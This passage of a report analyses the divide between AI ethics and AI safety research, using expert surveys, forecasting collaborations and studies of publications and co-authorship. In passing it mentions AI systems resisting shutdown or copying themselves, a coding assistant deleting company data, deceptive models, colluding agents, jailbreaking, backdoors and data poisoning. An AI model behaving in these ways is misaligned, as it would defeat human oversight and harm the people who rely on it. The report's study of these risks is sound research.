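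In this study, the experts also rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise. The average participant claimed about eight of the 24 areas. Environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163. Saeri and colleagues consider it possible that specialists tend to think their own subject is especially serious. If so, every risk will receive a high rating from somebody. Ethics researchers could rate discrimination as severe, and safety researchers could rate misalignment as severe, without either group rating the other's subject. The combined list would then make it look as if each group recognized the other's concerns.

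Severity ratings also don't force experts to choose between risks. An expert can call all 24 risks severe, but a ministry with money for three programmes has to leave out 21. The question about top concerns was closer to the ministry's problem, and the experts' answers to it were scattered. A survey could go further by asking participants to divide an imaginary budget among the risks. This would reveal more about the priority charge than a severity scale, since an ethics researcher who thinks extinction would be terrible may still not want to spend anything on preventing it.

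### An invented example

The effect of a broad category is easiest to see with numbers. Researchers often compare two rankings with Spearman's coefficient, written ρ. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula for rankings without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that an item receives. In this invented example, groups A and B rank five hazards:

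| Hazard | Rank by A | Rank by B | *d*² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fraud | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Privacy leaks | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A journalist could fairly report that the groups largely agree and that both put loss of control first.

Now suppose that the researchers replace "loss of control" with two more specific hazards. One is that a system resists shutdown, and the other is that a person cannot contest an automated decision. The groups rank the other four hazards in the same order as before:

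| Hazard | Rank by A | Rank by B | *d*² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A system resists shutdown | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fraud | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Privacy leaks | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A person cannot contest an automated decision | 6 | 1 | 25 |

The sum is now 54 and *n* is 6, so ρ = 1 − 324/210, or about −0.54. The correlation changed without anyone changing their mind, because the original label let each group rank a different fear first.

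Splitting a category doesn't always lower ρ. If both groups had ranked resistance to shutdown first and uncontestable decisions sixth, ρ would have risen slightly, to about 0.89. How far ρ falls also depends on the length of the list. If two groups ranked 24 risks identically, and the top risk were then split into two halves that each came first for one group and last for the other, ρ would fall from 1 to about 0.56, which many readers would still call moderate agreement.

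The reversal in the example has two possible explanations. The groups may have understood "loss of control" differently, which would fit the definitions charge. Or both groups may have understood that the term covered both hazards, and each ranked it first because of the hazard it cared about. In that case, they would disagree about priorities, and a clearer definition wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

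### Comparisons between professions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides some of the comparison that the Delphi study lacks. It repeatedly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, industry figures and policy specialists, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reported no systematic differences between the four professions' forecasts in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

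That result does not mean that experts agree, because two professions can have nearly the same average while their members disagree widely among themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from 339 experts and found that disagreement between individuals accounted for roughly half of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty for the other half. The professions also don't correspond to the communities in this dispute, since a computer scientist may work on either fairness or extinction risk.

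Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), comes a little closer. Its 111 participants had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked with it professionally for at least a year. They reported how well they knew safety research, what they objected to in it, and whether particular arguments changed their views. The survey divided them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. AI ethics had no separate category, so comparing the three groups would show how safety researchers differ from other technical experts but very little about how they differ from ethicists.

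LEAP also shows that groups can agree on the size of AI's effect while disagreeing about whether it will be good. In April and May 2026, its participants estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance on average, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 34 percent. Their figures for level 9 were 24 and 23 percent. But someone who expects AI to end disease and someone who expects it to end humanity could both choose level 10. Asked directly about the next 20 years in the United States, 57.5 percent of the experts expected a positive overall effect, compared with 69.8 percent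 of the superforecasters.

One of the panel's early questions asked participants, in effect, to predict the panel's eventual judgement rather than give their own. People who guess what their colleagues will say may produce a consensus that few of them hold. After critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers, the institute revised its report and launch post.

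### Disagreement that survived eight weeks of discussion

A ranking shows where people disagree but not why. The best-known attempt to find out why is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the collaboration, which covered only AI, in April and May 2023. It followed the institute's summer 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the main threats to humanity.

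The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes two groups of eleven. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

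The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a system could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views in a way that theoretical arguments had not. Concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. The institute calculated that resolving one of the strongest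 cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The questions most informative to each group were also mostly different. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in evidence that AI systems seek power.

The groups were surprisingly close on some points. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. The sceptics also saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The agreement on this second forecast depended on a broader category of harm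 as well as a longer period, so it is open to the same doubt as agreement on the broad categories in the Delphi study.

The groups still disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for such systems, and how well society would respond. The concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute thought a difference in outlook lay behind these estimates. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, and they pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived as their starting point.

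The institute also considered whether the groups had simply misunderstood each other, and found moderate evidence against this because participants could summarise the opposing case well. However, a commenter on the summary pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its opening claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Even so, the project gives reason to doubt that clear definitions bring people together, because the participants shared a definition of the outcome and had weeks to clear up misunderstandings, yet their final estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

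The project is limited evidence about AI ethics and AI safety. It had only 22 participants, and the institute selected them because they disagreed. The sceptics were mainly forecasters, and people who doubt that AI will kill everyone do not necessarily study AI ethics topics such as biased policing. Small changes in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and about 41 percent said that it was complicated.

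Later evidence has not settled which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. People are also slow to revise their views. In LEAP, 74 percent of participants who estimated AI's effect on society in both 2025 and 2026 stayed within one level of their first answer.

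*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that well-known figures made in podcast interviews. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about extinction mainly because they made different predictions about whether people could control advanced AI and recover from its failures. A dispute about jobs was also mostly about predictions. In a third dispute, about AI companions, the speakers disagreed about what human connection is and whether an artificial version could count, which no forecast can settle. Three disputes are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that the charge about definitions will fit some risks much better than others.

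### Testing the definitions charge

The surveys do show that one label can have several meanings, and "catastrophic" is an example. The Delphi study called a risk catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars in losses, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by 2030. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the same year. One Delphi participant pointed out that if a million software engineers with salaries of 100,000 dollars each lost a year's work, the damage would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. A safety researcher who means extinction and an economist who means mass unemployment could therefore both report a high risk of catastrophe, though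 only the safety researcher would mean what this report calls catastrophic risk.

The written comments show similar differences within single risks. Under "loss of human agency and autonomy", one expert was thinking of people who became emotionally dependent on chatbots and killed themselves. Another feared that society would come to rely on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could turn off. Both had good reason to give the risk a high rating, but rules for companion chatbots would do little about the second danger. Under misalignment, one expert counted a coding assistant that deleted a company's data as a system pursuing its own goal, while others denied that AI has goals at all.

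Experts can also appear to disagree because they interpret a term differently. One expert rated governments as only minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, although most of the panel gave them a high rating for most risks. The expert explained that governments should hold the responsible companies to account, much as a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come before the court. Many of those who gave governments a higher rating probably also wanted them to hold companies to account.

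None of this proves the definitions charge, which is true only if the meanings divide along community lines, because the comments are anonymous and don't identify the communities of the people who wrote them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find such a division in the vocabulary of published papers, but a survey average can't show whether it affected the ratings. The correlation between the communities' rankings wouldn't settle the question either. It could be high even if the charge were true, as the invented example shows, and it could be low even if people understood each other perfectly, since they may still disagree about how likely or how important something is.

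A better survey would check that both communities apply a label to the same cases before asking anyone to rate the risk. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim without giving a reason. If only one community counted this as loss of control, the researchers would know to have that case ranked separately.

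## Studies of published papers: shared words, separate literatures

Researchers usually have to explain their terms in papers, so published work can partly replace such a survey. Two large studies have compared the literatures of AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the topics each community writes about, and Roytburg and Miller examined who co-authors papers with whom.

### Sorting the papers

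For AI safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers from laboratories and individual researchers to 383 from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), their earlier review of mainly peer-reviewed research. They left out work on narrow applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids. With the papers from the two ethics conferences, the total was about 3,550 (they report both 3,550 and 3,555).

A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, using the full text of all but 19 papers. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field as a field, 2 if it cites it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread, and 4 if they are the central topic. The integration scale measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper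 scores 1 if it stays within one field's framing, 2 if it merely contains topics or techniques from both, 3 if it argues that the fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint definition, method or proposal. The scales have no midpoint because the model might default to it in unclear cases.

Scores of 1 and 2 count as low. The combinations of low and high scores give four modes of engagement:

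| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. One ethics paper called worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns", since a system has to work at all before it can work too well. One safety paper rejected the goal of building full ethical agents and called for stable, safe machines instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can expose hidden assumptions but can also turn into personal attacks and put off newcomers. Much of the dispute in these papers was about how capable AI can become, not about moral values.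 People can disagree about that factual question while using words in the same way.

In one example of compartmentalized coexistence, a team thought developers should not decide alone how a language model should behave, so it held a public deliberation exercise to help. The team combined methods from both fields but hardly discussed the main concerns of AI safety. Coexistence of this kind can keep a coalition visible, but it can also leave problems between the fields unstudied or lead one field to reinvent the other's ideas.

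Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of critical bridging include Prunkl and Whittlestone's criticism of the near-term and long-term labels, and Stix and Maas's case for shared policies. The second is a slightly odd example because Stix and Maas advised people to bypass some of their disagreements.

### What the counts show

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers. Of the rest, 72 are in compartmentalized coexistence, 59 in critical bridging and 32 in radical confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scales also put a paper in this category if those tensions weren't relevant to its subject. Covering a topic from the other field doesn't count as engagement, so a safety paper about fairness gets the lowest engagement score unless it addresses AI ethics as a field.

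Many of the safety papers also have little to do with the public dispute. The laboratories on the list include Google Research and Meta, which do a great deal of general research. The most common specific risk in the safety papers was poor modelling choices by developers, which 282 papers addressed. Only 34 addressed AI agents that resist being shut down. A paper about modelling choices would not normally include a section on social justice, so much of the 95.4 percent is probably ordinary specialization.

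Among the other 163 papers, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to show compartmentalized coexistence, and they were also more likely to attempt critical bridging. All three differences were statistically significant.

About 40 percent of safety papers refer to AI ethics, while 25 percent of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Most of these references are superficial on both sides. Among papers that mention the other field, 6.7 percent of safety papers and 5.5 percent of ethics papers fall into compartmentalized coexistence, a difference that is not significant. This only weakly supports the legitimacy charge, because safety researchers do place ethical concerns beside their own without discussing them, but ethics researchers who mention safety do the same about as often. Confrontation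 is still more common in ethics papers, at 5.5 percent of those that mention safety, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers that mention ethics.

These counts depend on a language model's judgement. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 random papers from the rest. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model.

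The check also covered only 100 of the nearly 3,400 papers the model classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, the model could plausibly have missed engagement in up to 3 percent of the rest, or about 100 papers, which is large compared with 163. Disengagement would still be by far the largest category, but comparisons among the rare modes could change.

### What each side means by the shared words

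Some words appear almost entirely in one literature. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, only ethics papers discussed racial disparity, injustice and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Only safety papers used terms for catastrophic risk and for backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. These words can't create false agreement between the two communities, because only one of them uses each word.

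One critique is that the ethics and safety communities use the same words to mean different things. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives several examples of terms with more than one meaning. "Alignment" can mean fitting a system to one user or to the values of a whole society, and "control" can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of safeguards for artificial general intelligence. "Trustworthiness" may refer to robustness, transparency or many other things. But the agenda describes variation across communities in general, so it doesn't show that ethics and safety researchers use these terms differently.

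Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's seven shared risk categories allow a closer comparison, because we can ask for each one whether a policy could satisfy only one side.

This could happen most easily with interpretability. Ethics researchers study people affected by automated decisions who receive no explanation, an unsuitable one, or one they can't act on. Someone refused a loan, for example, may want to know what to change before applying again. Safety researchers concentrate on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour so that people can monitor and control it. A law requiring companies to inspect their models' internals could help detect a deceptive system without giving the loan applicant a reason for the refusal. The applicant could benefit from a right to an explanation, but that explanation could leave any deception undetected.

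The methods overlap more than the purposes do. Both fields use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affected a result, and autoencoders, which compress data into a simpler form. Ethics researchers use autoencoders to look for bias in what a model has learned, while safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can understand. *Mechanistic?* (2024) notes that "mechanistic interpretability" sometimes means any research by a particular community that grew out of AI safety, whatever its methods. Older research on interpreting language models came from another community. In such cases, people may use different names for similar work, which is the opposite of what the definitions charge describes.

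On governance, both fields worry about conflicting jurisdictions, missing standards and weak international coordination. Ethics researchers mainly want to establish who is liable when AI causes harm and to hold those people accountable. Safety researchers are more interested in keeping systems robust and reliable from development through deployment. These aims are usually compatible, since a government can require tests before release and still let injured people sue afterwards. But a bill that included only one of them could still be described as AI governance, and someone might support it without realizing that it omits the aim they care about.

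Data transparency is similar. The ethics side's concerns, such as copyright, require a record of where data came from, while the safety side's concerns, such as memorisation, require information about what the data contains and how it affects the model. A public register could include both, although one designed by a single community might leave out what the other needs.

Ethics and safety researchers come closest on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. Both groups study the same faults in these tests: inflated scores, unsuitable measures and test questions that leak into the training data. Ethics researchers ask whether good scores hide unfair outcomes, while safety researchers look for poor performance, fragility, misuse and capabilities that people can't control. A rule against training on the test questions would help both groups.

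Two other categories follow the same pattern. To study what happens when conditions change after training, safety papers measure how far a system's performance falls, and ethics papers measure whether it becomes less fair. Safety papers tend to attribute badly specified requirements to a poor understanding of how the system works, while ethics papers more often look at misunderstandings between people and systems, or at biases that appear only in use.

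Ethics and safety researchers mean similar things by misuse but give it very different weight. Ethics researchers have long studied immoral commands to robots, and some now study jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from). But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned only seven ethics papers to their category for jailbreaking and cyberattacks, while 82 safety papers addressed jailbreaking alone. A joint statement against misuse would therefore address a subject that is central to safety research but marginal in ethics research. This fits the criticism that the two fields have different priorities better than the criticism that they define shared terms differently.

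"Alignment" is harder to judge. Some papers use the word for something unrelated to values, such as whether two mathematical quantities point in the same direction. Researchers who do mean values have noticed the double meaning, and often argue openly about whose values count. About 31 percent of critical bridging papers and 31 percent of radical confrontation papers discussed moral reasoning as a way to reduce risk, compared with about 10 percent of disengaged papers. The figures for teaching systems human preferences were about 25, 38 and 10 percent. Bridging papers might use a safety technique to decide whose morality a system should follow, while confrontational papers might deny that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

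### Discrimination as a risk and fairness as a method

If researchers mention the other field's concerns only for show, their papers should discuss its worries more often than its solutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this pattern in the three rare modes. In each, between 42 and 50 percent of papers addressed discrimination, exclusion or toxic content as a risk, compared with 35 percent of disengaged papers. Only 18 to 25 percent addressed ways of measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30 percent of disengaged papers.

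They found the same drop for automated decisions. Papers in the rare modes were more likely to address risks such as opaque or inaccessible decision systems (36 to 41 percent, compared with 27 percent) but less likely to offer methods for making systems transparent (3 to 10 percent, compared with 19 percent).

This pattern is not an established result, though a critic could take it as evidence of "rhetorical cover". The individual differences were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which researchers make because some differences will appear by chance when they compare dozens of categories. The pattern did appear in every rare mode, which makes it worth following up.

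The pattern also has a less suspicious explanation. Papers about the relationship between two fields tend to discuss values and institutions, so they contain fewer technical methods of any kind. None of the 59 critical bridging papers dealt with making systems robust to attack or unusual inputs, a standard safety subject that appeared in 20 percent of disengaged papers, and the difference was significant. The drop in fairness methods also appeared in radical confrontation, where 26 of the 32 papers came from AI ethics. Those researchers were very unlikely to be bringing up discrimination to win favor with their own field.

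### Five problems for both fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh respond to the divide by proposing "bridging problems", which both fields could study without first agreeing on a philosophy. This also responds to the criticism about definitions, because if a problem is specific enough, people from both communities can tell whether they are talking about the same thing.

To look for such problems, the study used a language model to record the positions that the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions, about 71 percent were endorsements, 26 percent were conditional, and only 1.4 percent rejected a risk or remedy outright. Nobody checked this analysis against independent human judgement. The two fields raised the 15 main themes at similar rates, with no significant differences, but a sample of 163 papers could easily miss moderate differences.

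The first proposal is a joint account of what evaluations can prove. About three-quarters of the papers from each field discussed the evidence behind safety claims. An ethics paper criticized many benchmarks for not clearly defining what they measure. A safety paper found that a technique for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead be detecting something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Both papers raise the concern that a test may not measure what its name suggests. The objection about definitions is weak here, because either field could use the other's standard for a valid test.

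The second is to study how safeguards interfere with each other. Methods that reduce toxic language can make a model's predictions more biased against marginalized groups. Another paper proved that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. Researchers could test combinations of safeguards and record who is harmed when they conflict. This work requires both fields, because someone who measured only toxicity would count the methods that reduce toxic language as a success.

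The third problem is open models. Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse models that anyone can download, while ethics researchers worry about who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want technical research that takes both concerns into account. Such research might reduce the conflict, for example by finding forms of access that help auditors more than attackers. But even if the two sides agreed on every definition, they could still disagree about whether to release a model.

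The fourth problem is the safety of many AI systems acting together. Each system may pass its own tests, but systems built from the same components could all fail in the same way or collude. Only six of the papers discussed this, so neither field has much of an established position to defend.

The last is public oversight of companies and countries that are racing to develop AI. Papers that discussed the race largely agreed that competition weakens precautions, but disagreed mainly about whether anyone could make cooperation credible and enforceable. Thirteen of the 38 critical bridging papers from AI safety discussed public oversight, compared with only one of the 21 from AI ethics. Seven of the 26 confrontational papers from AI ethics also discussed it. Some of the people with the most to contribute seem to be arguing against AI safety instead of working with it.

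The five proposals address the criticism about definitions fairly well where the problem is a measurable fault, as in the first two, but they do less about conflicts of priority. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases where the fields' goals may be incompatible, and they concede that bridging the fields could sometimes weaken governance. The list therefore shows that common work exists, but not how much of the dispute that work would resolve.

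### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors the same way, based on all of each author's papers.

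The main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They calculated the share of links that joined people from the same field.

Suppose a network has ten links. Five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two cross between the fields. Eight of the ten links stay within a field, so overall homophily is 80 percent. Seven links involve a safety researcher, and five of those stay within safety, so the figure for safety is 71 percent. The figure for ethics is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Both are lower than the overall figure because each crossing link counts against both fields but appears only once in the total.

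Overall homophily in the real network was 83.1 percent, with 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. If the same links had formed without regard to field, only about half would have connected researchers in the same field. Researchers in both communities tend to work with others in their own field.

The size of this preference is less certain. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 percent counted as mixed, but the three homophily figures are exactly consistent with each other if every link is one of the three types in the invented example, which has no separate category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent describes only the more specialized half of these researchers.

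The keywords may also exaggerate the separation. "Interpretability" and "explainability" were on the safety list, and "transparency" was on the ethics list, so two papers about explaining a refused loan could be placed in different fields because they used different terms. In a test, the keyword search alone wrongly accepted 41 percent of unrelated papers as safety research and 56 percent as ethics research. The language model removed most of these mistakes, and its decisions matched those of two human judges 91 and 94 percent of the time. But it only decided which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

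Some separation is also normal in science. According to *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision cite their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. These citation figures for three fields are not directly comparable with the co-authorship figures for two, but they do show that technical fields can stay largely separate without a public quarrel.

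### Removing the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. If a safety researcher has written with someone who has written with an ethics researcher, the chain between the two researchers has two steps. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1 percent of these shortest chains. The paper's abstract says that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of bridging connections, but the results behind this figure are about authors, not papers.

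To test how much the network depends on these people, Roytburg and Miller removed the authors with the most co-authors, in steps of 50 or 100, and measured the remaining network each time. They repeated the test on two kinds of random network. In one, they kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but rewired the links at random.

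| Authors removed | Overall homophily | Chains through the top 5% | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Removing 400 of the best-connected authors raised homophily to 90.7 percent and reduced links between the fields from 16.9 to 9.3 percent of the total. These authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields. A few retirements or changes of interest could make the fields noticeably more separate.

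Roytburg and Miller also say that connectivity collapses much faster than in the random networks, but their figures don't support this. Removing 200 authors reduced the share of chains through the top 5 percent by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. Shuffling the labels also barely reduced the initial concentration. Most of it therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, which would make them important connectors between almost any two groups. The preprint's abstract said that removing a small number of brokers "dramatically increases network segregation", but the version published in July 2026 omits that sentence.

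AI safety depends on similar brokers within its own field. *What holds AI safety together?*, by doctoral students in social science, mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers. People with more than one affiliation were less than 10 percent of these writers but over 60 percent of the quarter who did most to connect others. Commenters objected that 200 hand-picked papers were too few, and the students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger set.

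Roytburg and Miller's figures for distance also suggest a smaller divide. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random fellow ethics researcher. Within seven steps, cross-field pairs no longer differed significantly from the average for pairs within a field.

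### From separate authors to separate meanings

Whether researchers write together doesn't show whether they mean the same thing by terms like "benchmark" or "alignment". Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of shared ideas. They suggest that the barriers between the fields, which may include separate funding, are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, the charge that the fields define shared terms differently is weaker than it looks. But their data can't establish either view, because they counted collaborations and keywords and did not study what researchers meant by their terms.

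The choice of venues limits both studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from just two conferences, so they missed research published elsewhere, including work on law and philosophy. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much safety research first appears. The two studies therefore describe slightly different communities, so each only partly confirms the other's finding that the fields are separate.

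Neither study includes blogs, social media or open letters, where much of the dispute has taken place. Radical confrontation appears in less than 1 percent of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, but people may be more restrained in a conference paper than in a post. That restraint could also make researchers in the fields look more indifferent to each other than they are.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the language of titles and abstracts year by year. The two literatures have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. This could reflect real convergence, but AI writing tools may also be making scientific prose more uniform. Either explanation is compatible with the charge that the two communities define the same terms differently.

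## Experiments on attention: whether one risk crowds out another

According to the distraction argument, talk of catastrophe causes people to pay less attention to present harms. Counts of papers and co-authors can't test this causal claim, because they don't show what the public or a government would have noticed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers can test part of it in experiments by showing people material about one risk and then measuring how much they worry about another.

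### The premises of the distraction argument

Critics mostly make the argument in interviews and opinion pieces, which seldom spell out every step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from such sources. In their version, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
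- AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.

The linking premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Each of the four effects is an empirical claim that a pattern exists and that talk of extinction caused it. The linking premise is largely empirical too, since it depends on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another. But "distracts" also contains a value judgement. Someone who leaves a meeting because the building is on fire has stopped attending to the meeting, and nobody would call that a distraction. Critics therefore need to show both that attention moved and that it should have stayed where it was.

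Swoboda and colleagues find most of the premises poorly supported. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have also been prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. They point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They also cite recent laws and orders on present harms. They accept, however, that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current AI might prioritise removing bias and toxic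 content from training data, which might seem useless to someone worried about extinction.

These replies vary in strength. ChatGPT is a convincing rival explanation for the money. One apology from Google is weak evidence of how companies usually talk, and a company that silences its staff about safety might still prefer to discuss the distant future in public. The reconstruction also makes the critics' premise harder to defend than necessary by joining the four effects with "and". Disproving any one of them would make the premise false, although a single effect might be enough to distract a legislature. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and has an interest in the answer.

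### Huw Price's reply to *Nature*

The value judgement was the subject of an exchange that began in June 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. The editorial described warnings of extinction as fearmongering that encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in a 2023 preprint, which was published in a journal in May 2024.

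*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Airlines operate about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species. People therefore have to be extremely sure before they set the danger aside, but need much less evidence to justify investigating it. Price thought that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that sure.

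One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price finds the objection reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts have given are far from tiny.

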